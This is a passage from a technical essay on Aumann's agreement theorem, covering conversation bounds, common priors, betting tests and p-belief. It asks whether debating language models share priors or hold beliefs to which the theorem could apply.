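In the four-state example, the agents reach the same posteriors they would have reached by sharing their information, but this does not always happen. Suppose two agents each roll a fair die in private and consider the event that they rolled the same number. Whatever an agent rolled, the other die matches it with probability 1/6. Both posteriors are 1/6 in every state, so they are common knowledge from the start, and announcing them gives neither agent new information. If the agents told each other their rolls instead, they would know whether the numbers matched.

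Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis recognised this gap but showed that, if the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 a single step of their process takes the agents to the posterior they would reach by sharing everything. Such a prior almost never gives two different cells exactly the same posterior, so each agent can work out the other's cell from the figure the other announces. Suppose the dice are slightly biased, and the six faces have probabilities of 16.4%, 16.5%, 16.6%, 16.7%, 16.8% and 17.0%. An agent who rolled the last face now announces 17.0%, and the other agent can infer the roll from that figure.

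The need for exact figures makes this less reassuring. Agents who rounded to the nearest five per cent would say 15% whatever they rolled, and would be no better off than with fair dice. The agents would also need to share a prior accurate to a tenth of a percentage point.

Agents can also agree too early. Suppose a coin lands either heads 90% of the time or tails 90% of the time, and the two biases are equally likely. Someone flips it twice. Two agents each see one flip, chosen independently at random. Each knows which flip it saw but not which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both assign a 90% probability to the coin being biased towards heads.

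Their posteriors match, but this is not common knowledge, since the first agent doesn't know whether the second saw heads or tails. When the first agent says "90%", the second learns that the first saw heads too. This is additional evidence for the heads-biased coin only if they saw different flips. The probability of both agents seeing heads is (0.9 + 0.81)/2 = 0.855 with the heads-biased coin and (0.1 + 0.01)/2 = 0.055 with the other. The second agent's new posterior is 0.855/0.91, or about 94%, and the first agent moves to the same figure after hearing it. A debate that stopped as soon as the answers matched would have ended at 90%.

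Even 94% differs from what they would have concluded by sharing the evidence itself. Saying which flip each had seen would have led them to 90% if it was the same flip, or about 99% if they had seen different ones.

The agreed answer can also depend on who speaks first. *Rational Dialogs* (Polemarchakis, 2016) gives an example in which the agents become certain of the event if agent 1 speaks first, but settle on a probability of 1/2 if agent 2 does. Agent 1's first stated probability would reveal agent 1's cell, whereas agent 2's would exclude only one of three possibilities. After that, both agents would say 1/2 whatever they knew.

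A true public statement can make the result worse. Another of Polemarchakis's examples has six equally likely states laid out in a grid, where agent 1 learns the row and agent 2 learns the column.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | in A (true state) | not in A | no state |
| Row 2 | not in A | in A | not in A |
| Row 3 | no state | not in A | no state |

Agent 1's posterior is 1/2 in row 1, 1/3 in row 2 and 0 in row 3. When agent 1 says 1/2, agent 2 learns that the state is in row 1 and, already knowing the column, becomes certain of A. Suppose instead that before they talk, an authority announces that the state is not the one in row 2, column 3. Both agents already knew this, but agent 1 would now also say 1/2 in row 2, so agent 2 can no longer tell whether the state is in row 1 or row 2. Both agents settle on 1/2.

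### Why Alice should expect Bob to come round

Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050. Alice hears this and replies that she puts the chance at 90%. Aaronson, who uses this example, says she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, the same as her own. He might say 85% or 95%, depending on what else he knows. Aaronson credits the underlying result to the economist Robin Hanson.

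Alice had already taken Bob's 5% into account when she arrived at 90%. Across all the states in which she would have said 90% at this point, the average probability of the event is 90%. Bob now knows the true state is one of these, and his own information divides them into smaller groups. His possible new estimates are the averages within these groups, and they must average 90% when weighted by the probability of each group.

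The argument may not hold for Alice herself, a limit that Aaronson's statement of it omits. It averages over every state in which she would have announced that figure, but she may have privately ruled some of them out. In the four-state example, agent 1 says 1/2 but knows that agent 2 will answer 1/3. The average answer is 1/2 only if we include state 4, which agent 1 has ruled out. So the claim holds for a listener who has heard Alice's figure and has no private information, and it holds for Alice if her cell can be deduced from her figure. Aaronson's bound on the length of conversations requires the claim only for the listener.

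### How each revision reduces the expected error

The same averaging shows that revisions reduce error by a definite amount. Let f be the quantity the agents want to estimate, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For an event, f is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. Let e be the estimate someone would make with certain information, and e′ the estimate with that information and more. Since f − e = (f − e′) + (e′ − e), squaring and taking expectations under the common prior gives

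E[(f − e)²] = E[(f − e′)²] + E[(e′ − e)²] + 2E[(f − e′)(e′ − e)].

The last term is zero. Within any cell of the finer information, e′ − e is constant, and f − e′ averages zero because e′ is the average of f in that cell. Therefore

E[(f − e)²] − E[(f − e′)²] = E[(e′ − e)²].

In words, the expected squared error falls by exactly the expected squared change in the estimate.

We can check this for agent 2 in the four-state example. Before the conversation, agent 2's estimates in states 1 to 4 are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1, with a mean squared error of 1/6. Afterwards they are 1/2, 1/2, 0 and 1, with a mean squared error of 1/8. The estimates changed by 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 0, so the mean squared change is 1/24, which equals 1/6 − 1/8.

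The improvement is an average over the prior, so an agent can move the wrong way in a particular case. In state 2, for example, A does not occur, yet agent 2's probability for A rises from 1/3 to 1/2. If the shared prior is badly wrong, the identity guarantees nothing about the agents' actual errors.

### How many messages agreement takes

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that agreement takes finitely many steps, but the conversation could still be too long to carry out. Aaronson asked how many messages are needed for approximate agreement. He let Alice and Bob stop once their estimates are within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(δε²) messages.

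The proof applies the squared-error identity to two people. After Alice announces her estimate a, Bob knows a as well as what he knew before. His new estimate b therefore refines hers, and its expected squared error is lower by E[(b − a)²]. If b differs from a by more than ε with probability at least δ, the reduction is at least δε². Bob then announces b, and the same reasoning applies to Alice's next estimate. The expected squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) reductions of this size.

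Alice and Bob need at most 64 messages to agree within 1/4 with probability 3/4, for instance, and at most 1,000 to agree within 1/10 with probability 9/10. These limits do not depend on how much the two know, so they are the same whether each has ten relevant facts or ten million.

The digits of an estimate could carry a great deal of information, so Aaronson considered messages of only two bits. He imagined a listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information, so Alice and Bob can both calculate his current estimate. Each says "high" if their own estimate exceeds Charlie's by more than ε/4, "low" if it falls short by more than ε/4, and "medium" otherwise. The number of messages is still of order 1/(δε²), though with a much larger constant.

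Announcing estimates can be inefficient. Aaronson constructed cases in which reaching agreement this way takes nearly 1/ε² messages, because each announcement removes one disagreement and creates another of the same size. In those cases, the agents could instead agree after only two short messages by sending some of their private bits with increasing amounts of random noise. The best lower bound he could prove for protocols in general was much smaller, of order log(1/ε) bits.

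The result extends to N agents who can each talk only to certain others, provided that information can get from any agent to any other. Let d be the largest number of steps it takes to pass a message between two agents. A suitable order of announcements brings every pair to approximate agreement after a number of messages of order

Nd²/(δε²).

Here δ limits the chance of disagreement for each pair separately. To make all pairs agree at once with probability at least 1 − δ, Aaronson replaces δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by N².

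All these bounds assume a common prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption and studies agents who must agree about several tasks. For two agents and one task, the upper bound is of order D + 1/(δ²ε²), where D is the number of states. The bound now grows with D, which can be very large, since twenty independent yes-or-no facts already make over a million states.

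Even a short exchange of messages can require a lot of computation. To interpret a message, Bob has to consider what Alice would have said in every state, and her later messages depend on what she inferred from his. Aaronson asked whether agents with limited computing power could imitate this reasoning. He allowed them to evaluate f in any state and to draw random samples from the states that either agent might consider possible. Each agent builds a tree of samples to represent what the other might know, what the other might think they know, and so on, with one level for each message.

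Sampling gives only approximate estimates, and a small error could change which message an agent sends. Aaronson solved this by having even the ideal agents add random noise to their announcements. With this noise, even a referee who has unlimited computing power and sees the transcript and everything the agents know can hardly distinguish the imitation from a conversation between ideal agents.

The computation required does not depend on how much the agents know, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). With ε and δ both at 1/2, which is hardly agreement at all, the bound exceeds 2^36,864 evaluations and samples. Aaronson expected better analysis to reduce this, and pointed out that real agents can probably sample states consistent with what they have just heard, which his agents could not. As it stands, the result does not give a usable procedure.

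### When agreement implies accuracy

The dice example showed that agents can agree and still be far from the answer their combined evidence supports. Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021), in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, asked under what conditions agents who agree must be close to that answer. They call an agent accurate if its estimate is close to the one both agents would make if they shared all their information. An accurate agent can still be wrong about the world, because even the pooled estimate can be wrong.

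Their condition is that the agents' signals (pieces of private information) are substitutes, meaning that each signal is worth less to someone who already has the other. Two copies of the same report are an extreme case. The dice are the opposite, because each roll is worthless alone but the rolls together determine the answer.

The precise condition, called rectangle substitutes, has to hold whenever we restrict Alice's signal to some set S and Bob's to some set T, as the messages in a conversation do. Write err for the expected squared error given this restriction. Charlie knows only S and T, while Alice and Bob each also know their own signal. The condition is

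err(Bob) − err(Alice and Bob together) ≤ err(Charlie) − err(Alice).

The left side measures how much Alice's signal helps Bob, and the right side measures how much it helps Charlie. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a random bit and want to know whether the bits differ. Learning Alice's bit would reduce Bob's error from 1/4 to 0 but would not reduce Charlie's, so the condition fails.

Frongillo and colleagues proved that, under this condition, agreement implies accuracy, whatever protocol produced it. If a quarter of the expected squared difference between the two estimates is at most ε, each agent's expected squared distance from the pooled estimate is at most 10ε^(1/3). The proof divides the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals, placed so that the two estimates usually fall in the same one. Bob can then usually guess which interval Alice's estimate is in, so being told would barely change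 his own estimate. If Charlie knew the interval, Alice's full signal would be worth little to him, because it could move his estimate only within that interval. By the substitutes condition, her signal is worth no more to Bob than to Charlie.

The guarantee puts the agents within about 0.1 of the pooled estimate, in root-mean-square terms, only if their estimates typically differ by no more than about 0.00006. The condition is also strong because it must hold for every choice of S and T, although Frongillo and colleagues show that small average violations add only a correspondingly small error. It also ensures that agents who are close to agreement stay fairly close, whereas in general, as Aaronson noted, agents can nearly agree for many steps and then disagree violently.

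Decisions raise the same problem as estimates. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with shared interests who repeatedly announce which action they think best. In a two-agent version of one of its examples, each agent receives a random digit from 0 to 9, and they must name the last digit of the sum. A correct answer scores almost 1, or very slightly more if the answer is 0. Whatever digit an agent holds, all ten answers are equally likely, so both agents say 0 because of the small bonus, and further announcements don't change this. They are right 10% of the time, although they could always be right if they told each other their digits.

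Bedaywi and colleagues also distinguish the first agreement from lasting agreement, which no further announcement could change. In another example, two agents hold numbers that are either equal or one apart, and must say which. Equality is somewhat more likely than either neighbouring number, but less likely than the two neighbours combined. An agent therefore says "different" unless its number is at the end of the range, where it has only one neighbour.

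Suppose the range is 1 to 100 and both agents hold 50. In the first round both say "different", which rules out 1 and 100. The ends are now 2 and 99, so both say "different" again in the next round. They agree on this wrong answer for 49 rounds and both say "equal" only in the fiftieth. They could have settled the question at the start by each saying whether their number was odd or even.

Bedaywi and colleagues conclude that it is better to look for a short, useful protocol than for agreement. They prove that if one exists, an efficient algorithm can find a protocol that does nearly as well and whose length does not depend on how many observations the agents might have made. They also show that a short protocol exists under the structural assumptions, such as substitutes, that earlier work used to guarantee good results from agreement.

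### What a transcript reveals about rationality

Rational agents can repeat themselves, reverse suddenly or agree on a wrong answer for 49 rounds. *Rational Dialogues* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 2023) proves that, with one exception, any finite sequence of stated probabilities can open a rational conversation, given a suitable state space, common prior and pair of partitions. The exception is that if one agent says 0 or 1, the other must immediately say the same, because a rational agent's certainty amounts to a proof.

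In a transcript that reads 90%, 20%, 20%, the first speaker starts out confident and gives in as soon as the second speaks. This can be correct, even though it looks like weakness. Suppose there are three states with probabilities 0.875, 0.025 and 0.1, and the event occurs in the first two. The first speaker has no private information and says 90%. The second knows only whether the first state holds, and would say 100% if it did. When the second says 20% instead, the first speaker excludes that state and gets 0.025/0.125, which is 20%.

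The general proof works backwards from the end of the transcript. Suppose we have a context that produces everything after the opening figure. We give each of the first speaker's cells two more states, one in which the event occurs and one in which it does not. We weight them so that the first speaker would give the desired opening figure in every cell, so the figure reveals nothing. The second speaker can recognise the added states and would answer 0 or 1 in them. Any other answer rules them all out, and the conversation continues as in the original context. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis use this method to build a conversation in which both agents say 1/4 twice and then both move to 3/4. In another, one agent stays at 3/4 throughout while the other says 1/4 twice before moving to 3/4.

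An observer who has only the figures therefore cannot tell whether the speakers are rational. Speakers who are stubborn or who give in may still be rational, while two agents who split the difference at every turn, without drawing any inference from what they hear, also produce figures that fit some rational context. Similarly, if one language model adopts another's answer at once, an observer cannot tell from the exchange of answers alone whether it responded to evidence or simply complied.

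The theorem does not show that the required context is plausible, or that the speakers were in it. An experimenter who controls what each agent is told can calculate what a Bayesian with a given prior should say and compare that with what the agent says. Given many conversations about questions with known answers, an observer can also check whether revisions reduce squared error by as much as the identity predicts. Agents can pass this test of frequencies without being Bayesian.

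## Do learned models share a prior and common knowledge?

An experimenter needs a prior to calculate what a Bayesian would have said in a debate, and Aumann's framework assumes that all the agents have the same one. Economists and philosophers have long disputed whether rational people must share a prior. Much of the dispute is about where priors come from, which is obscure for a person but partly documented for a language model.

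### The dispute over the common prior

Aumann took from Harsanyi the view that only information should make people's probabilities differ. This is hard to reconcile with Savage's theory, which derives both utilities and probabilities separately for each decision maker. Economists accept that tastes differ from person to person, and in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory* (1995), Morris asks why they have been so unwilling to treat probabilities as personal too. One common answer is that a theorist who may give each agent any prior can explain almost any behaviour. That is a reason to assume a common prior when modelling a market, but it doesn't show that two actual agents have one.

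In *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (1998), the economist Faruk Gul questioned whether the common prior assumption has a clear meaning. He considers two readings of the framework. In the first, the states and partitions only encode what the agents believe now, including their beliefs about each other. The agents never held the prior, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to have held the same one. In the second, the agents did hold the prior at an earlier stage. Gul calls this reading distinctively non-Bayesian and finds the common prior problematic under it.

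Another defence of the common-prior assumption starts from whatever caused two people's priors to differ. Aaronson observes that we can go back to a time before the first such influence, when the two people still had the same prior, and treat everything that came later as information. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extended this reasoning even to differences in DNA. In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, they suggest that people typically disagree because of random influences on belief and because their priors include the belief that they reason better than others. People disapprove of such self-favouring priors in others.

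Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, turned this into a formal argument. He gives each agent a pre-prior qᵢ, which covers both the state of the world and the question of which agent receives which prior. He then requires, for every event E,

qᵢ(E | p₁, …, pₙ) = pᵢ(E).

If agent i started from the pre-prior and learned only which priors everyone had received, agent i would assign E the same probability that its own prior does.

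Suppose agent 1's prior gives E a probability of 0.7 and agent 2's gives it 0.4. By Hanson's condition, agent 1's pre-prior for E is 0.7 conditional on this assignment of priors and 0.4 conditional on the two priors being swapped. So agent 1 must think that E is more likely in worlds where agent 1 received the higher prior. Agent 1 cannot think this if it believes the priors were assigned by a process unrelated to E, such as ordinary genetic inheritance. Agents who agree that their priors came from such a process must therefore have the same prior.

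Suppose a developer trains two language models by the same recipe but with different random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training data, and the models then report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for E. The seeds are unrelated to whether E is true, so an agent that met Hanson's condition could not keep its probability after learning that the seeds explained the difference. With models from different developers, one training process might produce more accurate probabilities, but if both models accepted that account of their origins, both should favour the same probability. Hanson's condition is a standard for rational agents, and ordinary training does not enforce it. His argument therefore gives models a reason to revise their priors but does not show that they already share one.

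### What would a model's prior be?

We can identify a model's prior with at least three things, assuming that its stated probabilities can count as beliefs at all.

| What counts as the prior | Two copies of a model | Two fine-tunes of one base model | Two model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| The distribution the weights define | same | different | different |
| The pretraining distribution | same | same | similar where the training text overlaps |
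| An idealised starting point | same | same, if fine-tuning counts as evidence | same, if one starting point can cover both designs |

The most literal candidate for a model's prior is the probability distribution its weights define. A language model gives a probability for each next piece of text given what came before, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole text. The prompt is like private information, so two copies of a model with different documents in their prompts resemble two of Aumann's agents with the same prior but different cells. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so two fine-tunes of the same base model no longer have the same prior in this sense.

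This candidate suits debates between copies of one model, though copies also share their errors. Its drawback is that the distribution covers texts rather than states of the world, and how often a text continues with "yes" is not the same as how likely the answer is to be yes. Copies can also give different answers to an identical prompt just because the software draws each answer at random from the same probabilities.

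The pretraining distribution is the mixture of text from which a developer draws examples in the first and longest stage of training. Fine-tunes of one base model share it, and different model families share much of it if their developers all used the public web. But each network only approximates this distribution, in its own way, and fine-tuning then moves the model away from it. Overlapping text may explain why two models give similar answers, but Aumann's proof requires both posteriors to come from conditioning a single distribution.

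The third candidate is an idealised prior from before all training, with every training example counted as evidence. This is closest to Harsanyi's view, since it turns differences between models into differences in information. Even models from two different families could then share a prior. But not all training is evidence. Suppose a developer rewards one fine-tune for sounding sure, and its probability for some event rises from 0.6 to 0.8. The fine-tune has learned nothing about the event, so calling the change "information" would preserve the common prior in name only. Gul's first objection also applies, because a network with random starting weights outputs noise and has no beliefs that could serve as a common prior.

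### A test that needs no history

One can instead ask whether the agents' present beliefs fit a common prior, even if they never held it. Bonanno and Nehring took this approach in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information* (1996), in response to objections like Gul's. The best-known test uses bets. Hellman, in *Almost Common Priors* (2013), credits it to Morris and, independently, Yossi Feinberg, and recommends a 1998 paper by Samet for its most accessible proof.

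A bet between two agents assigns them payoffs f₁ and f₂ that add up to zero in every state. The bet is agreeable if, in every state, each agent expects to gain given what it knows in that state. The theorem is that, when there are finitely many states, the agents have a common prior exactly when no agreeable bet exists.

One direction follows from averaging. If the agents have a common prior and agent 1 expects to gain in every cell, then f₁ has a positive expected value under the prior. The same holds for agent 2 and f₂. But f₁ and f₂ add up to zero everywhere, so their expected values also add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

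The proof of the other direction is geometric. Many priors give the same posteriors, because conditioning depends on the proportions within each cell, not on the cell's total weight. The priors that fit an agent's posteriors are all the weighted averages of those posteriors, so they form a convex set. If two agents have no common prior, their sets do not overlap. A plane can then separate the sets, and its coefficients give the payoffs of an agreeable bet.

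Suppose two models receive the same prompt, have no private information, and report probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4 for an event A. If the second model sells the first a contract for 0.55 that pays 1 if A occurs, the first expects to gain 0.70 − 0.55 = 0.15 and the second expects to gain 0.55 − 0.40 = 0.15. Because neither has private information, each would report the same probability in every state, so the bet is agreeable and no common prior fits the two models. The same conclusion follows at any price strictly between 0.4 and 0.7.

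This argument depends on the absence of private information. In Aumann's four-state example, the posteriors at the true state are 1/2 and 1/3, so a bet on A at a price of 0.4 would also look good to both agents. But in state 4, agent 2 is certain of A and would refuse to sell, so the bet is not agreeable, and the agents do have a common prior. If we treat training as private information, as the idealised starting point requires, models that report 0.7 and 0.4 could also have a common prior. Their reports would rule one out only once they had become common knowledge.

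Asking the models about each other would not settle whether they share a prior. An experimenter might ask each model for its probability, then what it expects the other to say, then what it expects the other to expect, and so on. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, proved that no finite number of such levels can rule out a common prior, as long as the agents' priors give positive probability to the same states. For any number of levels, he could construct agents with a common prior whose beliefs match the observed ones up to that level. To apply the betting test, the experimenter has to control what information the models have.

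Different starting points do not rule out a common prior either. Hellman gives an example with eight states. Player 1 starts by assigning probability 1/9 to each of states 1 to 6 and 1/6 to each of states 7 and 8. Player 2 starts with 1/16 for each of states 1 to 4 and 3/16 for each of states 5 to 8. Player 1 then learns which of the cells {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8} contains the true state, and player 2 learns which of {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6, 7, 8} contains it.

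Within each of these cells, the player gives every state the same starting probability, so the posteriors are equal too. A common prior of 1/8 for every state would have produced the same posteriors, so no agreeable bet exists after the players receive their information. Before that, they could have bet on the event {7, 8}, to which player 1 gave a probability of 1/3 and player 2 gave 3/8. Two model families with different training histories could likewise pass the test on some questions, given some information, and fail it on others.

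Hellman also measures how far agents are from sharing a prior. The distance between an agent's prior and a compromise distribution for the group is the sum of their absolute differences over all states. The prior distance δ is the smallest average distance across agents that can be achieved by choosing one compromise and, for each agent, a prior that fits its posteriors. In the case of 0.7 and 0.4, a compromise of 0.55 differs from each model by 0.15 on A and by 0.15 on its complement, so δ is 0.3.

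Hellman proves that if two agents' posteriors for an event are common knowledge, they can differ by at most δ, the prior distance. The two models' posteriors differ by exactly δ. If δ were 0.02, they could differ by no more than two percentage points. Nearly common priors also make bets unattractive. With δ below one in a billion, a bet might need stakes of billions of dollars to offer each side an expected gain of more than a few pennies. So Aumann's conclusion weakens gradually as priors move apart.

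### What a shared transcript makes public

Models in a debate usually read the same transcript. If every model receives it, and this is common knowledge, then each model's reports are common knowledge too. A developer can easily break this condition, for example by shortening the transcript for one model or by giving the models no indication of what the others receive.

Aumann's agents need to know how each speaker's reports depend on its information, and even a perfectly shared transcript doesn't show this. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 that a program contains a bug, and then reads only that another model reports 0.7. If the other model also started from 0.5, ran an informative test and would have reported 0.3 after the opposite result, the first model should move to 0.7. If the other model reports 0.7 for every program, the first model should stay at 0.5. If the other model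 normally reports 0.9 and drops to 0.7 only after finding evidence against a bug, the first model should move below 0.5.

Written reasons help because they can reveal a model's evidence as well as its conclusion. But the reader still needs some idea of what the other model would have written about a program without bugs, because a model that can argue fluently for a bug in any program provides little evidence when it does so.

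A shared prior need not be common knowledge. Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* (2015), points out that Aumann's defence supports only the claim that rational agents in fact update on a common prior, not that they know what this prior is, let alone that it is common knowledge. For example, two copies of one model could debate without either having any indication that the other is a copy.

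If two copies did have this information, each could in principle run itself on the prompts that the other might have received and see what it would have reported, which people cannot do for one another. Aaronson raises a puzzle about agents who try this. If their brains store n bits each, reasoning about every possible state of those brains would seem to take more than n bits. He leaves the puzzle open, but notes that only a small part of what an agent stores is likely to be relevant to the topic.

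When two models come from different families, one may be unable to tell whether the other's high estimate reflects favourable evidence or an optimistic prior. Sethi and Yildiz (2009) study this problem in *Public Disagreement*, where agents with different priors repeatedly announce their beliefs. When the priors are correlated, the announcements eventually reveal all the private information, although the agents may still disagree. When the priors are independent and each agent knows only their own, some private information stays hidden. A developer could reduce this problem by showing each model the other's past answers to similar questions, so that it could estimate how high or low the other's answers tend to be.

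### When a message might not arrive

A small chance of losing a message prevents common knowledge but need not do much damage. Suppose two models each receive a transcript with 95% probability, independently. A model that receives it can't be certain that the other did too, so even when both have the transcript, the fact that they both have it is not common knowledge.

Dov Monderer and Samet introduced a weaker notion than common knowledge in 1989. An event is common p-belief if everyone gives it a probability of at least p, everyone gives a probability of at least p to everyone doing so, and so on. Here p is a number, not the prior. In the example, whenever both models have the transcript, each gives a probability of 95% to both having it. The same holds at every further level, so it is common 0.95-belief that both have it.

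Monderer and Samet proved that if two agents have a common prior and their posteriors for an event are common p-belief, the posteriors differ by at most 2(1 − p). For p = 0.95, the maximum difference is 0.10.

Let E be the event that both models have the transcript. Suppose the first model's posterior for A is q₁ throughout E and the second's is q₂. Take the union of the first model's cells that overlap E. By Aumann's averaging argument, the probability of A given this union is q₁. At least 95% of the union's probability lies inside E, so q₁ can differ from the probability of A given E by at most 0.05. The same holds for q₂, so the two posteriors are at most 0.10 apart.

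A closer calculation halves this limit, so the posteriors can differ by no more than 1 − p. For p = 0.95, if a is the probability of A given E, both posteriors must lie between 0.95a and 0.95a + 0.05. Two models with a common prior could therefore keep reporting 0.7 and 0.4 only if their reports were not common p-belief for any p above 0.7. An occasional lost message would not explain a gap of that size. It is much more likely that the models lack a common prior or that one doesn't know how the other's information maps to its reports.

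### Agreement without a common prior

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, asks how much communication agents need if they start from different priors. There are N agents, human or artificial, and M tasks. Each task j has a finite set of states and a function fⱼ, which assigns every state a value between 0 and 1, such as how acceptable an AI system's answer would be. The agents reach agreement if, for every task and every pair of agents i and k, their expected values satisfy

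Pr(|Eᵢ[fⱼ] − Eₖ[fⱼ]| ≤ εⱼ) > 1 − δⱼ.

As in Aaronson's work, εⱼ is the permitted gap and δⱼ limits the chance of exceeding it. Nayebi drops the common prior but keeps much of Aumann's framework. The agents still update as Bayesians, and their information partitions are common knowledge.

Nayebi proves three lower bounds on the number of bits the agents must exchange in the worst case. The most general one applies to every protocol and is of order

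MN² log(1/ε).

The proof in Nayebi's 2025 version gives the agents a uniform common prior, so the communication needed to reach agreement grows with the number of tasks and pairs of agents even when everyone starts from the same beliefs.

The next bound covers "smooth" protocols, which end with the agents' posteriors at most cν apart, where ν is the distance between their priors and c is a constant below one half. The bound is of order MN²(ν + log(1/ε)). Since ν is at most 1 in this result, it adds little to the bound.

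The number of states enters only in the last bound. Writing D for the number of states in the smallest task, it is of order

MN²(Dν + log(1/ε)).

With a million states and ν = 0.5, the term Dν alone is half a million. But the bound also assumes that the agents' partitions connect all the states with no redundant links, that each bit of a message changes the likelihoods by at most a constant factor, and that the agents first establish a common prior through a particular set of equations. The bound shows that this approach requires a lot of communication when there are many states, but leaves open whether a different protocol could require less.

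Nayebi's upper bound for two agents and one task extends to any number of both. With D now the number of states in the largest task, the agents need a number of messages of order

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term covers the communication needed to reach a common prior, in which the agents announce their expected values until their posteriors fit one. The second covers the conversation that continues from that prior, which is like Aaronson's. In a June 2026 talk on the paper, Nayebi notes that D is usually exponentially large in practice. For agents with limited computing power, the paper's bound on the time required is itself exponential in D. Nayebi concludes that developers should align AI systems with a small set of objectives and concentrate on the states that matter most for safety.

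The first term relies on a theorem of Hellman's about learning. Whenever an agent learns something, its partition becomes finer, and more priors fit its posteriors. Two agents with D states and c cells between them will have a common prior after at most D − c + 1 refinements. The models that report 0.7 and 0.4 have two states, A and not-A, and one cell each, so one refinement is enough. If the first model learns whether A is true, it becomes certain either way, which is compatible with every prior, including the second model's 0.4.

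Nayebi's proof assumes that, as long as agents disagree, one of them will soon receive a surprising message and refine its partition. This assumption fails for these two models because each would report the same figure whether or not A is true, so neither report rules out a state. Under the paper's updating rule, they could exchange 0.7 and 0.4 forever without learning anything, and the upper bound does not hold for them. They need evidence from outside the conversation, such as the result of a test that neither has seen.

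## Do language models have beliefs the theorem could apply to?

A test that offers bets to a model reporting a probability of 0.7 treats that figure as the model's posterior. Konigsberg argues in *Can AI Agents Agree to Disagree?* that language models have no posteriors, because they have no beliefs. This is the most basic objection to applying Aumann's theorem to language models, but the text is an unsubmitted draft that sketches its main result without a full proof. Its reference list also includes a note to verify the citations before submission.

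### Konigsberg's argument

Konigsberg considers three reasons why models might answer the same question differently. They might have different priors, lack the computing power to reason as Bayesians would, or have no beliefs. Konigsberg accepts that priors and computing power play a part but considers the absence of beliefs fundamental.

Konigsberg starts from the fact that a language model assigns probabilities to texts rather than to states of the world. When a model writes that the chance of rain is 70%, this may only mean that such a sentence is a likely continuation of the prompt. Konigsberg also denies that a model revises a belief when it changes its answer during a debate, because the model is computing a new output from an input that now includes another model's reply. On this account, beliefs also require a subject with a stake in the matter and a coherent view of the world.

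A separate argument concerns information, and it would apply even if models had beliefs. Aumann's agents disagree because they have observed different things. In the notation used so far, they genuinely disagree about an event A at state ω if

p(A | P₁(ω)) ≠ p(A | P₂(ω)).

Two models that receive the same prompt x have observed the same thing. Let f₁ and f₂ be the functions by which they turn a prompt into a distribution over answers. The models then differ because

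f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x),

or because random draws from similar distributions came out differently. Konigsberg calls this pseudo-disagreement. When two Bayesians with a common prior compare posteriors, each can rule out states of the world. When two models pseudo-disagree, Konigsberg argues, an observer learns something about the models but nothing about the world.

On this view, agreement between models is equally weak evidence. Three models trained on similar text may agree because of how they were built, so their consensus is not three independent confirmations. Debates and votes would then produce varied samples of text, and the models would have no private evidence to pool.

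### What an answer can reveal without a belief behind it

Aumann's proof requires only that an agent report the right conditional probability in each cell. A machine that printed the right figure for each input would meet this condition, even if it had no stake in the answer. It also doesn't matter whether the agent revises a belief or computes a fresh output, because a posterior in Aumann's model depends only on the prior and the current cell. A Bayesian who reconsiders all the evidence from scratch arrives at the same figure as one who updates step by step. Experimenters can test whether a language model's figures behave like conditional probabilities, as the theorem requires.

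A difference between functions can also be a difference in evidence, contrary to what the argument about information assumes. Suppose one developer's training text includes a report that a bridge has closed, and another developer collected its text before the closure. The two models give different answers to the same prompt asking whether the bridge is open. This counts as pseudo-disagreement by Konigsberg's definition, yet one model answers "no" because its training text contained a fact that was missing from the other's.

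Konigsberg replies that differences between trained models are information about the models and not about the world, but information about an instrument can be both. A reading of 30 degrees is a fact about a thermometer, and it is evidence about the weather because the thermometer reads differently on cold days. Suppose a model labels 80% of true claims and 30% of false ones as true. Someone who gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, and then learns that the model labeled it true, should raise that probability to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.15), or about 73%. This calculation uses the model's record and requires no assumption about its beliefs.

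Konigsberg's case is stronger for repeated samples from one model, where the differences are described as "pure aleatoric noise", meaning randomness that no further information could reduce. If we already knew that a model answers "yes" to a prompt 60% of the time, we would learn nothing from one more "yes". But users do not know this proportion before they sample. Samples can also contain different reasoning. One may contain tests of small cases and another a search for a counterexample, and anyone can check a counterexample once it is written down.

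Konigsberg accepts that more samples can turn up a correct answer that a single sample would probably miss, and calls this search. Konigsberg also accepts that divergent answers can signal a difficult or ambiguous question, but regards this as a fact about how the question relates to the models' training. However, a signal of difficulty is also evidence about the answer. If unanimous votes are usually right and split votes are often wrong, a user should trust "yes" more after ten votes out of ten than after six out of ten. Shu has measured this link between unanimity and accuracy in debating models.

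So both sides can accept that a split vote is a sign of error and that a model's answer adds little to the answer of a similar model. They differ on when a disagreement counts as evidence. Konigsberg requires agents who have conditioned a shared prior on different observations. The opposing view requires only that the answers vary with the truth. That weaker standard lets a user learn from models that disagree, but it is not enough for Aumann's conclusion, which also requires the models to draw the right inferences from each other's answers.

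### Disagreement about a fully shared problem

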